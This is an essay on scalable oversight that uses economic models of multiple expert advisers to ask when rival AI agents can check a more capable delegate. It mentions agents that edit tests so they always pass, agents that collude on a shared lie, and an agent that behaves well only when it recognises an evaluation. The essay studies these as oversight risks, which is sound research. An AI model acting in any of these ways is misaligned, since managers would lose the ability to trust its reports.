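# When rival AI agents can check a more capable AI delegate: conditions drawn from the economics of multiple experts

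## The problem: relying on an agent that knows more than you do

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks the supervisor cannot check alone. In one family of proposals, a second AI system disputes what the first one reports, and a person, or a weaker model that people trust more, decides between the two. Economists had studied a similar arrangement for decades before anyone proposed it for AI. In their models, a decision-maker takes advice from experts who know more than she does and want her to do something other than what is best for her. How much she can learn depends on fairly specific conditions, most of which have a counterpart when the experts are AI agents.

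The principal is whoever hands over a task and then has to act on the result. The delegate is the AI agent that does the task and reports on it. Suppose a company's coding agent spends two days rewriting part of a payment service, runs the tests, and reports that they all pass and the new version is safe to release. The release manager is the principal. She has not read the changes and does not have time to read them all. Even if every test passes, that may be no evidence that the new version is safe. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that in slightly misconfigured training environments, AI systems often edit the test cases so that they always pass. The manager therefore considers asking a second agent, a rival, to contest the report. Whether that is worth doing depends partly on how much she could learn from the delegate alone.

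### What one biased expert can convey

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An expert observes the state of the world, a number θ, and sends the principal a message. The message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it does not itself change the expert's loss and the principal cannot check it. The principal then chooses an action a. In the simplest version, θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the principal's loss is (a − θ)², and the expert's loss is (a − θ − b)². The expert's bias, b, is the gap between the action the expert wants and the action that is best for the principal.

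For the payment service, θ is the share of customers who could safely get the new version this week, and a is the share the manager gives it to. If a is above θ, payments break, and if it is below θ, customers are kept waiting for a fix they need. A delegate with b = 0.1 wants a to be ten percentage points higher than is best for the manager, whatever θ is.

The manager therefore cannot believe an exact report. If she took the reported number at face value, a delegate that saw 0.5 would report 0.6 and get what it wanted. She would anticipate this and subtract 0.1, but then the delegate would do better to report 0.7, and so on.

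Coarse reports can still be credible because they don't let the delegate exaggerate a little. For example, the delegate might have only two messages, "narrow" and "wide". The manager takes "narrow" to mean that θ is below 0.3 and picks the midpoint, 0.15. She takes "wide" to mean that θ is above 0.3 and picks 0.65. If the delegate sees θ = 0.25, it wants 0.35, which is 0.20 from the lower action and 0.30 from the higher one, so it truthfully sends "narrow". If it sees θ = 0.35, it wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it truthfully sends "wide". The boundary is at 0.3 because a delegate that sees exactly that value wants 0.4, halfway between the two actions, and doesn't care which message it sends.

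The same reasoning applies at every boundary when there are more intervals. Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the arithmetic. At a boundary, the expert's preferred action must lie midway between the midpoints of the two neighbouring intervals. If their lengths are ℓ (lower) and ℓ′ (upper), that means ℓ/2 + b = ℓ′/2 − b, or ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b. Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. An expert who always wants a higher action can be fairly precise about low states, where exaggeration is not what the principal suspects, and only vague about high ones. With N intervals, the first of length ℓ₁, the lengths add up to Nℓ₁ + 2N(N − 1)b. The total has to equal 1 and ℓ₁ has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if

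2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.1, two intervals give 0.4, which is below the limit of 1, and three give 1.2, which is above it, so the delegate can convey at most two. The first interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, which gives the split above. An interval of length ℓ contributes ℓ³/12 to the principal's expected loss, so her total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. With no advice she would pick 0.5 and have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The advice is therefore worth having, even though it amounts to a single yes or no. At b = 0.01, seven intervals fit and the loss drops to about 0.003. Once b reaches 0.25, not even two fit, and the principal gains nothing by asking.

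These figures describe the best equilibrium, meaning the most informative set of strategies from which neither party gains by departing alone. It is not the only one. As Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, notes, there is always also a "babbling" equilibrium in which the principal ignores the messages and the expert consequently has no reason to put anything into them. (The original proof that the interval equilibria exist had some errors in it. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

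The delegate loses from this too. With b = 0.1, its expected loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it could tell the manager everything and be believed. But it cannot commit in advance not to exaggerate once it has seen θ.

So far, language models seem to reveal much more than this expert does. Hasani Balyani and colleagues put four of them in the expert's role for 12,000 messages, at several levels of bias. On a scale where 0 is babbling and 1 is full revelation, the models' messages scored between 0.78 and 0.94, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 in the best equilibrium. Mostly the models reported the true number plus a roughly constant amount that grew with their bias, so a manager who knows the bias could subtract that amount. Instructing the models to maximise their own payoff had a negligible effect. These results are reassuring about the models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude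 Sonnet 4.5 and are now well behind the frontier. But nobody had trained these four inside the game, so the results are less reassuring about a model that has gone through many rounds of training in which wider releases earned more reward. Hasani Balyani and colleagues mention simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents that learned by reinforcement inside the game tended to convey less as the bias grew.

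### Cheap talk, disclosure and persuasion

The interval result assumes that the principal cannot check messages and that neither party can commit in advance to how it will act. If either assumption fails, the result can change completely. Economists have separate models for these cases, but people often confuse them, partly because the same term is used for different models. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that games in which experts can withhold information but not lie are called both "persuasion" and "verifiable disclosure" games. More recent work usually uses "persuasion" to mean something else.

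A small example shows the difference between them. The manager must either release this version or not. Half of all versions like it are safe, and she releases only if she is at least 75% sure that this one is. The delegate wants it released whether or not it is safe.

Under cheap talk, she learns nothing from the delegate. If some wording led her to release a version, the delegate would use it for safe and unsafe versions alike. So no wording can raise her confidence that a version is safe above 50%, and she never releases one.

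Now suppose the delegate has verifiable evidence, which it can withhold but cannot fake. For example, each safe version might produce a clean log on a test server that the delegate cannot alter. The delegate will show the log whenever there is one, so if it shows nothing, the manager can conclude that the version is unsafe. She releases the safe half of the versions and no others. *Verification Required* (2026), which applies both kinds of model to AI persuasion, describes the general pattern, usually called unraveling: when evidence is easy to provide and check, silence becomes suspicious and the truth comes out step by step.

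In the third kind of model, which economists call Bayesian persuasion, the expert commits to a rule for what it will reveal before it sees the state. The delegate might bind itself to a test procedure that passes every safe version and a third of the unsafe ones. A pass then means a 75% chance of safety, which is just enough for the manager to release. She releases two thirds of the time, and a quarter of what she releases is unsafe. She understands all of this and has no reason to act differently, but the delegate gets the whole gain from its commitment, and she is no better off than if she had never released anything.

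So it matters who commits. Wolitzky distinguishes the expert's commitment to a disclosure policy from the principal's commitment to a decision rule, in which she states in advance what she will do after each possible message. The principal's commitment widens the range of outcomes she can bring about, since she no longer needs to find her promised action attractive when the time comes. Neither cheap talk nor evidence is always better for the expert. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) finds that every equilibrium with verifiable messages can be better for the expert than every cheap-talk equilibrium, and that the reverse can also happen. A theorem about one kind of model can therefore, at best, suggest what holds in another.

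Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk is the natural starting point for AI advisers, which usually speak after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to a policy. This probably applies to only part of a coding agent's report. The agent's summary is cheap talk, but the manager also receives evidence in the same report, in the form of the changed code and the server's logs.

### Debate and consultancy

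The best-known proposal for adding a second AI agent is debate (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018, *AI safety via debate*). Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. That agent wins and the other loses. The plan was to train a model by having it play both sides, and its success depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat that claim as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

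In the release example, the delegate answers that the version is safe. The rival objects that it is not, because the refund tests changed on the second day. The delegate replies that the refund rules themselves had changed, and cites the request that changed them. The rival answers that the request covers only one country. Eventually the dispute narrows to something the manager can check herself, such as the text of that request, so she doesn't have to read the rest of the code. Later protocols, including the one by Li and colleagues, make this narrowing explicit by having one agent break its claim into parts.

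Two features of the original game are often overlooked. First, the agents may choose the same answer, so a rival that finds nothing wrong can agree, whereas most later experiments assign the sides. Second, Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a training method, and after training the model can give its answer without a debate. The manager, however, wants a live check on one particular report.

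In the 2018 paper's one experiment, two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit and each named a digit. They then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the agents chose the pixels, with one arguing for the truth and the other for a lie fixed in advance. This was a toy experiment, since the classifier was frozen and neither agent could fake a pixel, but it showed that an honest agent's choice of evidence can make up for a dishonest agent's misleading choice.

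Measuring what an opponent adds requires a baseline without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual baseline, consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one of two answers and a coin flip decides whether it is the right one. The experts were people, many of them competitive student debaters, who had read a short story. The judges had not read the story and saw only the experts' arguments and short quotations that the software verified as genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the judges' accuracy did not differ between debate and consultancy.

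*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that the coin flip makes consultancy easy to beat, because it forces the consultant to argue for a wrong answer half the time. That paper also tried open consultancy, where the consultant picks its own side. The judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had picked the right answer or the wrong one, so judging did little to filter out wrong answers. In related experiments described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. These results matter outside the laboratory, including for the release manager reading the delegate's report, because a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

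### The conditions

With two experts, economists have models in which the principal learns everything, even though either expert alone would have misled her. Those models, and the case for debate, lean on conditions that a real pair of AI agents may or may not meet. Four of them come up again and again:

- Opposed incentives. The rival has to gain when a false claim by the delegate fails. If both agents earn credit for a release that goes ahead, the rival has no reason to look for faults. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty and saw the trouble with it: without a prior definition of honesty, the two could agree on a consistent lie.
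- Verifiable evidence. Some of what the agents show has to be impossible to fake. Irving and colleagues give the case of a coin flip that nobody ever reveals, which two agents cannot usefully debate. For the manager the unfakeable item might be the server log.
- Commitment. The principal has to settle in advance how arguments turn into a verdict, and then stick to it. A manager who announces that any unanswered objection blocks the release, and then releases anyway because a deadline is close, gives the rival little reason to dig next time.
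- A competent judge. Whoever decides has to get the last step right, when the dispute is as small as the agents can make it. Irving and colleagues worried that people may simply side with whatever they already believed.

No single theorem needs all four. Cheap-talk models with two experts do without evidence, for instance.

A fifth condition, that the rival knows what the delegate knows, gets much less attention because the models assume it from the start. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) derives its results for two experts who both observe the state perfectly. Irving and colleagues ask for debaters of about equal strength, and get them by using the same model on both sides, but equally able debaters can still know different things. A copy of the coding agent that receives only the finished code and the report is as able as the delegate,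 but it does not know that one refund test failed on the first evening and passed only on the fourth try. The experiments do not test this gap, because both agents saw the whole digit and both debaters had read the story.

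## Opposed biases: when two unreliable advisers reveal the truth

Suppose the release manager finds a rival that knows everything the delegate knows. All the results in this section assume such a rival, and experts who observe the state with error come later. Both agents' messages are still cheap talk. Whether she can learn the truth from them depends on the directions of the agents' biases, whether one agent hears the other before it speaks, and how many separate things she has to decide.

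### Advice in turn

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two experts one after the other about a single number. It proves that she never learns everything this way. Consulting both experts always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but is never worth more than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction.

A like-minded second expert is useless to the manager. For example, if θ = 0.5, a delegate with a bias of 0.1 wants 0.6 and a second agent with a bias of 0.2 wants 0.7. The manager knows that both want too wide a release, so she plans to act on the lower of their two figures. The delegate speaks first and says 0.6. The second agent has no reason to bring the figure down, so it says 0.6 or more, and the manager acts on 0.6, as the delegate wanted. If the second agent speaks first, it says 0.7, the delegate then says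 0.6, and the result is the same. If the manager discounts the figures for exaggeration, she is back in the guessing game she had with one expert.

If the second agent is instead a cautious rival with a bias of −0.2, it wants too narrow a release. The manager can let it cut the delegate's figure, but only by at least 0.4, because a smaller cut could tempt it to object to a true report. When the delegate truthfully says 0.5, for example, the rival wants 0.3 and would prefer any figure between 0.1 and 0.5 to the truth. If the delegate says 0.6 when θ is 0.5, the rival can cut the figure to 0.2. It does so because 0.2 is 0.1 from the figure it wants, while 0.6 is 0.3 away, and the delegate ends up much worse off than if it had told the truth.

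This breaks down for low states. If θ is 0.1, the delegate wants 0.2 and says so. The only cuts the manager would accept go to −0.2 or below, and she can't release a version to a negative number of customers, so the exaggeration stands. Any other plan fails in the same way at the bottom of the scale, because no cut available there would deter small lies without also being one the rival would sometimes make against a truthful report.

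Krishna and Morgan found that full revelation becomes possible with opposed experts if the debate is extended to include a rebuttal. The example can be extended to show how this might work. When the delegate's claim is below 0.4, the rival may answer with a lower figure. If the delegate then concedes, the manager acts on the rival's figure. If it stands firm, she acts on the rival's figure plus 0.2 (twice the delegate's bias) or on the original claim, whichever is higher.

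Suppose again that θ is 0.1, the delegate claims 0.2, and the rival says 0.1. The delegate wants 0.2, but if it stands firm it gets 0.3, which is no closer to 0.2 than 0.1 is. It gains nothing by exaggerating and may as well concede. Now suppose θ is 0.2 and the rival still says 0.1. The delegate then wants 0.3, so it stands firm and gets it. The rival wanted 0, so its false objection has made the outcome worse for it by moving it from 0.2 to 0.3. The rebuttal works because the delegate's preferred response to a challenge depends on the true state, so the manager can infer from that response whether the objection was sound.

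She doesn't need to commit to any of this in advance. In equilibrium the delegate tells the truth and the rival never objects, so under the theory she can hold any beliefs after an objection, including ones that make the planned response look best to her. This freedom helps the proof, but it is also a weakness that recurs in most of the results below.

### Separate reports

The problem with two over-eager agents arose because the second could hear the first. If they report separately, the manager can learn θ exactly by taking the lower figure. In a working version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (1999) credits this observation to Krishna and Morgan.

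In the earlier example, θ = 0.5 and the biases are 0.1 and 0.2. If the delegate expects the other agent to report 0.5, reporting 0.6 changes nothing, since the manager still acts on 0.5, and reporting 0.4 moves her away from what the delegate wants. The second agent faces the same choice, so neither can gain by misreporting if the other reports truthfully. This holds for any two positive biases. A manager with two agents biased in the same direction would do much better to question them separately than to let one comment on the other's report, as normally happens in a debate.

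But both agents do better if they lie together. If both report 0.6, the manager acts on 0.6, which is the delegate's favourite action and is closer to the 0.7 the second agent wants. Given her rule, this is also an equilibrium between the two agents, so they only need a chance to agree on it beforehand. Battaglini calls an equilibrium collusion-proof if, with the principal's rule held fixed, the experts have no other equilibrium that is better for them. The lower-report rule fails this test. The rule also fails if each expert has some small probability of observing a random state instead of the true one, because two different reports may then mean that one expert is mistaken, and the manager has no reason to side with the lower report.

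Full revelation on a single number is also sometimes possible when the agents have opposed biases and report separately. Battaglini's exact condition is that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than 0.5. A delegate with a bias of +0.1 and a rival with a bias of −0.2 meet this condition. If the delegate reports 0.6 and the rival reports 0.5, the manager chooses 0 and releases to nobody, which leaves whichever agent lied worse off. If the delegate lied, it gets 0 when the truth would have given it 0.5. If the rival lied, it gets 0 when the truth would have given it 0.6, which is closer to the 0.4 it wanted. When the biases are too large, for some pairs of reports no single action would make the liar worse off whichever agent it was.

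It is hard to believe a manager would behave as this equilibrium requires. After hearing 0.6 and 0.5, she has to believe that θ is 0, which neither agent suggested. Battaglini describes such equilibria as theoretically possible but not plausible, and shows that truthful equilibria of this kind also disappear once experts occasionally make mistakes. In a different model, where the manager could commit to punishing every disagreement, she would not need this belief.

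### Two decisions at once

Battaglini (2002), in the published version of the paper, proved that full revelation becomes generically possible when the principal has to decide two things. This means that it fails only for special combinations of biases, however large the conflict of interest.

In the simplest case, one adviser has a bias of (b, 0) and the other has a bias of (0, b). Suppose the manager must choose the share of customers who get the new version and the share of transactions that staff will review by hand for the first week. The delegate wants the release share to be b higher than is best but agrees with her about the reviews. The rival wants the review share to be b higher than is best but agrees with her about the release. The manager asks the rival about the release and the delegate about the reviews, and ignores whatever else they say.

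Let the right answers be 0.5 and 0.3, and let b be 0.2. If the rival truthfully reports 0.5 for the release, the delegate can't affect that figure, and its loss is

(0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2)² + (a₂ − 0.3)²,

where a₂ is the review share that the manager chooses after hearing from it. The first term is 0.04 whatever the delegate does. The second is smallest when a₂ is 0.3, so it reports 0.3. The rival is in the same position with the two decisions swapped. No pair of answers contradicts another, since each agent answers a different question, so the manager never needs an odd belief about what a contradiction means.

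Both agents would gain by colluding. If each added 0.1 to its figure, each one's loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.02. But once the rival has added 0.1 to the release share, the delegate still does best by reporting the reviews truthfully, so the agreement fails. Battaglini shows that with quadratic losses his equilibrium is collusion-proof in general. This result covers agreements that each agent keeps only while doing so is in its own interest. Two AI agents that could bind themselves to a joint plan, or that cared about each other's payoff, could still collude.

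The method also works when the biases don't line up with the manager's own two decisions. Write the biases as vectors b₁ and b₂ and the state as θ. She asks expert 2 for the number b₁·θ and expert 1 for the number b₂·θ, and then picks the action a that satisfies

b₁·a = (expert 2's report) and b₂·a = (expert 1's report).

If expert 2 is truthful, expert 1 can only move the action along the line through θ perpendicular to its own bias, b₁. The point on that line closest to expert 1's ideal point, θ + b₁, is θ itself, so expert 1 can't do better than tell the truth. In effect, each expert reports only on the direction in which it and the principal agree.

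The two equations have a single solution only if b₁ and b₂ don't lie on one line through the origin. If they do, both equations give the same combination of the two decisions. Suppose the rival's bias is (−0.2, 0) instead of (0, 0.2), so the delegate wants a wider release, the rival wants a narrower one, and both agree with the manager about the reviews. Either will tell her the right review share, but she can't trust either on the release, where she again faces the problem of a single number and its awkward beliefs. Biases of (0.1, 0) and (0.2, 0) fail in the same way. Battaglini's method therefore doesn't work for exact opponents, who are probably what most people imagine when they think of setting one adviser against another.

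In theory, even the slightest angle between the biases is enough to reveal the truth, but a small angle would be fragile in practice. The point where two nearly parallel lines cross moves a long way when either line shifts. If the angle is about 6 degrees, an error of 0.01 in one report can move the manager's action by about 0.1.

Battaglini opens the 1999 version with the 1977 US House debate on the Clean Air Act. Supporters of tighter regulation talked almost entirely about health and the environment, while opponents talked about jobs in the car industry. The example shows two lobbies informing Congress about different things, but it fits the equilibrium only loosely. In the equilibrium, the House would listen to each lobby on the matter where it was unbiased, but these lobbies presumably chose the matters they cared about most. AI agents might do the same if they choose their own subjects,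 so the manager would have to assign the questions.

### When the choices have limits

Battaglini's theorem assumes that the state can take any value, even an impossible one such as a release to −30% of customers. Real choices have limits, and Ambrus and Takahashi showed that these limits matter a great deal.

In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One analyst wants too much for education and the other too much for the military. Using Battaglini's method, she asks the second analyst about education and the first about the military. Suppose the right shares are 50% for education and 40% for the military, but the second analyst says 70% for education while the first tells the truth. The two figures add up to 110%, so she knows someone lied but not who, and she still has to spend the budget. The method fails unless she has a response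 that would leave either analyst worse off for lying.

Suppose expert 1 reports θ and expert 2 reports θ′. Equilibrium only has to deter lies by one expert at a time, so either the true state is θ′ and expert 1 lied, or it is θ and expert 2 lied. In state θ′, expert 1 prefers an action to the truthful one if it lies strictly inside the ball with centre θ′ + b₁ and radius |b₁|, and in state θ, expert 2 does if it lies strictly inside the ball with centre θ + b₂ and radius |b₂|. To deter both lies, the principal needs an action outside both balls. Her possible actions are the averages of possible states, since she always picks her best estimate of the state. A fully revealing equilibrium therefore exists if and only if, for every pair of states θ and θ′, at least one of those averages lies outside both balls.

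Larger biases mean larger balls, so more extreme experts can only make full revelation harder. Full revelation is always possible if the sizes of the biases add up to at most half the greatest distance between two possible states. On the scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.5, as before. When the possible states form a disc of radius 1, full revelation requires either that the two biases point in exactly the same direction or that neither is larger than 1.

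When biases are large, two agents with opposed biases can be harder to check than two with similar biases. Ambrus and Takahashi find that full revelation survives biases of any size only if some possible state is the worst for both experts, meaning that no other state lies further in the direction opposite to either expert's bias. The principal can then respond to contradictory reports with the action that suits that state. Suppose both of the manager's decisions run from 0 to 1. If both agents want more of everything, the worst outcome for each is (0, 0), and she can use it to deter either one from lying. If one agent wants more of everything and the other wants less, their worst outcomes are at opposite corners, so with large enough biases no single response deters both.

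Even then, a sensible manager would not respond to a tiny discrepancy with the worst possible outcome, so Ambrus and Takahashi also looked for equilibria in which nearly identical reports lead to an action close to both. If the set of states is two-dimensional with a smooth edge, no fully revealing equilibrium has this property, however small the biases are, unless they point in the same direction.

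### When the principal is unsure of the biases

So far we have assumed that the manager knows each agent's bias. *Robustness of Full Revelation in Multisender Cheap Talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) drops that assumption. Each agent knows its own bias, but the manager knows only that the bias's direction lies within some range, and the bias may be of any size. The options available to her may also be limited.

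They prove that full revelation is possible if and only if it would be possible for every pair of directions within the two ranges. The principal needs a response to contradictory reports that would punish a liar whatever its bias. If revelation would fail for even one possible pair, full revelation is impossible, however unlikely that pair is.

She can still learn the truth if she knows that neither agent ever wants less of anything than is best for her. She can take the lower figure for the release and the lower figure for the reviews, even if they come from different agents. An agent then gains nothing by exaggerating, and understating would move her decision away from what it wants. She doesn't need to know how strong either bias is, or which decision it mainly concerns. Meyer and colleagues generalize this as the min rule and show that it achieves full revelation whenever any rule can.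 It also responds to small discrepancies with small corrections, so it avoids the extreme punishments that make some other equilibria implausible. But if the first agent may want a wider release and more reviewing, while the second may want a narrower release and more reviewing, full revelation is impossible, even if both agents in fact want more of everything.

Battaglini's method fails too, because the manager has to know the directions of the biases to choose the questions. Suppose she thinks the delegate's bias is (0.2, 0), but the true direction is 10 degrees off, making the bias about (0.197, 0.035). She asks it about the reviews, where she thinks it has no bias, and it overstates the right share by 0.035. That error may be tolerable, but it grows in proportion to the bias, so the claim that size doesn't matter holds only if she has the direction exactly right.

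### Which equilibrium would agents reach?

All of these results show that a fully revealing equilibrium exists, but not that two actual agents would reach it. The babbling equilibrium still exists with two experts, and Ambrus and Takahashi say that such models have a severe multiplicity of equilibria, some of which rest on implausible beliefs.

This seems especially important for AI agents, whose strategies are learned in training. If the manager, or the model standing in for her, has learned to ignore both agents, training gives neither agent an incentive to become more informative. A training run could also settle on something in between. We can't predict from the theorems alone which of these will happen.

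Experiments with people give some evidence about which equilibria are easy to find. Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, recruited 249 students at New York University to play a version of Battaglini's game. The state was a pair of points, one on each of two circles marked in degrees, with 129,600 equally likely combinations. Two senders saw both points and each recommended a position on each circle. A receiver, who knew the senders' biases but not the state, then chose the final positions. Players earned up to $20 a round, depending on how close the result was to their own ideal. The circles have no edges, so no pair of reports could point to an impossible state, which made the design especially favorable to Battaglini's equilibrium.

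In the easiest version, one sender's ideal was 60 degrees off on the first circle and correct on the second, and the other sender's was the reverse. The other two versions rotated these biases, so each sender was biased on both circles. In the most rotated version, the senders' biases were 45 degrees in opposite directions on the first circle and 45 degrees in the same direction on the second. Full revelation was an equilibrium in all three versions. On a scale where 0% is babbling and 100% is full revelation, receivers scored 77% in the easiest version, 57% in the intermediate one and 40% in the most rotated. They found the exact state in 23%, 0.2% and 0% of rounds, respectively.

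The senders were fairly consistent. Most recommended something near their own ideal point, as they might in a fully revealing equilibrium. Noise in their recommendations explains at most half of the lost information, and the receivers account for most of the rest. In the most rotated version, the two senders pull in opposite directions on the first circle, so the gap between their recommendations there shows how much they are exaggerating in total. If the gap is 90 degrees, the receiver should subtract 45 from their average recommendation on the second circle. The receivers hardly did this. They handled each circle separately, though often quite sensibly. This is a problem for a manager who plans to combine two agents' reports in her head, but less so if she knows the biases and lets a program do the subtraction.

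Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) used a much smaller game in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*. The state had two dimensions, left or right and up or down, and the receiver chose one of four matching actions. Each sender's favourite action differed from the receiver's, but each sender wanted the receiver to get one dimension right as long as the other sender told the truth about the other dimension. Receivers identified the state more often with two senders than with one.

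How well it worked depended on how much each sender had to trust the other. In one state of the main game, the first sender got 20 points if both senders told the truth. Lying earned the first sender nothing if the second was honest and 60 points if the second lied too. Honesty was the better choice only if the first sender thought there was at least a 9/13 (about 69%) chance that the second was honest. In a variant where honesty was the better choice whatever the other sender did, senders followed the equilibrium more closely.

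Restricting what senders could say produced the clearest improvement. When one could say only "left" or "right" and the other only "up" or "down", senders followed the equilibrium much more often and receivers nearly always believed them. Senders became less honest again when Lai and colleagues removed one of the four states, so that one pair of messages pointed to a state that didn't exist. In theory, honesty required receivers to answer that pair with one particular action at least 80% of the time, but they tended to choose others. This is a small-scale version of the problem that Ambrus and Takahashi found, and the participants didn't form the beliefs that would have solved it.

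The students had only a few rounds to learn, and trained agents may behave differently from humans. But the practical lesson is easy to apply. The manager should ask the delegate only about the reviews if that is all she intends to believe it about.

### What the manager has to know about the biases

Each method above requires the manager to know different things about the agents. For the lower-report rule, the manager needs to know the sign of both biases, but not their sizes. If θ is 0.5 and the biases are −0.1 and −0.2, the second agent can report 0.3 and get exactly the action it wants. In the rebuttal example, the manager needs to know the signs and also the size of the delegate's bias, because the manager has to add twice that amount when the delegate stands firm. Battaglini's method doesn't require the sizes, but it does require the exact directions. In his equilibrium the directions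 are also common knowledge among the agents, though neither agent has to know the other's ideal point.

The manager needs more than disagreement between the agents to learn the true state. Suppose each agent reports its own favourite action, roughly as Vespa and Wilson's senders did, and she hears 0.6 and 0.7. The state could be 0.5, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2. It could also be 0.65, with biases of −0.05 and 0.05, or 0.8, with biases of −0.2 and −0.1. The gap between the reports equals the difference between the two biases, so she can't use it to work out how much bias the agents share. It therefore gives her no reason to think that the state lies between the two reports.

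To find the shared part, she needs something from outside the exchange. She could test both agents on past releases whose outcomes she already knows and see which way each one errs, though this helps only if they behave the same way on a live release. Or she could try to create opposed biases by setting the agents' rewards herself.

Without either, a second copy of the delegate is a particularly doubtful rival. Both copies had the same training, so they probably have the same bias. Their answers may well differ, because language models' outputs vary from run to run, and the manager could easily mistake that variation for opposed biases. If the second copy comments on the first one's report, the manager is probably in the situation where Krishna and Morgan found that consulting a second expert is never worthwhile.

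## Partial opposition: misaligned agents whose biases cancel out

Directly opposed agents are hard to find, and when they report a single number, they reveal the truth only if the principal holds some odd beliefs. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) instead requires only that some weighted average of the agents' preferences come close to the principal's, even if each agent wants something quite different from what she wants.

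Write u(a, y) for how good action a is for the principal when the state is y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Uᵢ(a, y) for how good it is for agent i. The condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. The number ε is the largest gap between the average and the principal's own preferences. She doesn't need to know the weights, which only have to exist.

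### Three drug makers

Collina and colleagues' main example is a doctor who consults several medical AI models, each sponsored by a drug company. Every model wants patients to get better, but it also wants the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are three makers, and each gains 0.3 when the doctor chooses its drug and loses 0.15 when she chooses a competitor's. For a patient with a mild illness, the values might be:

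| Doctor's choice | Doctor | Maker A | Maker B | Maker C | Average of makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Drug B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Drug C | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| No drug | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

This patient needs no drug, but each maker most wants to sell its own. The gains and losses cancel (0.3 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0), so the makers' average exactly equals the doctor's column.

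Suppose half of the patients are like this one and the other half are seriously ill. For the seriously ill, the drugs are worth the same as before, but going without is worth only 0.3. The doctor can't tell the two groups apart. Without advice, she gives everyone drug A and gets 0.6 on average. If she could tell them apart, she would get 0.65. Maker A would rather she never found out. But makers B and C each get only 0.45 when she prescribes drug A, and 0.7 when she sends a mild patient home with nothing, so either of them gains by telling her which patients are mild.

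In general, if better information would help the doctor, it would also raise the average of the makers' payoffs, and so at least one maker's payoff. That maker would provide it. In equilibrium no maker can gain by changing what it reveals, so the doctor must already be doing as well as she can. If the average matches her preferences only to within ε, each side of the comparison can be off by ε, so she may lose up to 2ε.

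### What the guarantees assume

In the formal game, the AI designers move first. Each commits to a conversation rule that fixes how its model will respond to anything the user might say, much as releasing a model fixes its weights. The user sees all the rules, decides how to question the models, talks to each one privately and then acts. Collina and colleagues compare her result with what she would get from a single, perfectly aligned model. They prove three versions of the guarantee.

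One version assumes that a perfectly aligned model could tell her exactly which action is best. She then gets within 2ε of the benchmark in every equilibrium. Results for cheap talk are weaker because a babbling equilibrium always exists. Here she sees the rules and knows what each message means, so she will believe any agent that switches to an honest rule.

The argument requires the user to learn the value of each action exactly, because it adds up what each agent would gain from the same change in her behavior. If she learned these values only roughly, one agent's honest explanation might tip her towards one action and another's towards a different one.

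Another version deals with this by simplifying the user's behavior. In each round she honestly states how good she thinks each action is, and at the end she picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × estimated value). Small differences in what she has learned then change these probabilities only slightly. The randomness lowers the expected value of her choice by at most ln(number of actions)/λ, which is about 0.05 with ten actions and λ = 50. This version also assumes, roughly, that what the models know makes the user's own information less valuable to her, and vice versa.

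But the guarantee depends on how long they talk. With two actions, an estimation error of at most 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 120 trillion rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and real conversations may settle much sooner, but the theorem guarantees nothing useful for a conversation of ordinary length.

The remaining version drops these assumptions and changes the game. The user evaluates all the models, picks the one that gives her the best expected result, and talks only to that one. If the winner fell more than 2ε short of the benchmark, any other designer could take its place by offering the rule an aligned model would use, and by the averaging argument at least one designer would want to. (The designers who lose still care what the user does.)

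This seems the most practical version for the release manager, who could try several coding agents on old releases and hire one. It only works if the agent behaves the same way after she hires it as it did in the tests. An agent that can recognize evaluations and behaves better during them could win the contract and then fall far short of the benchmark.

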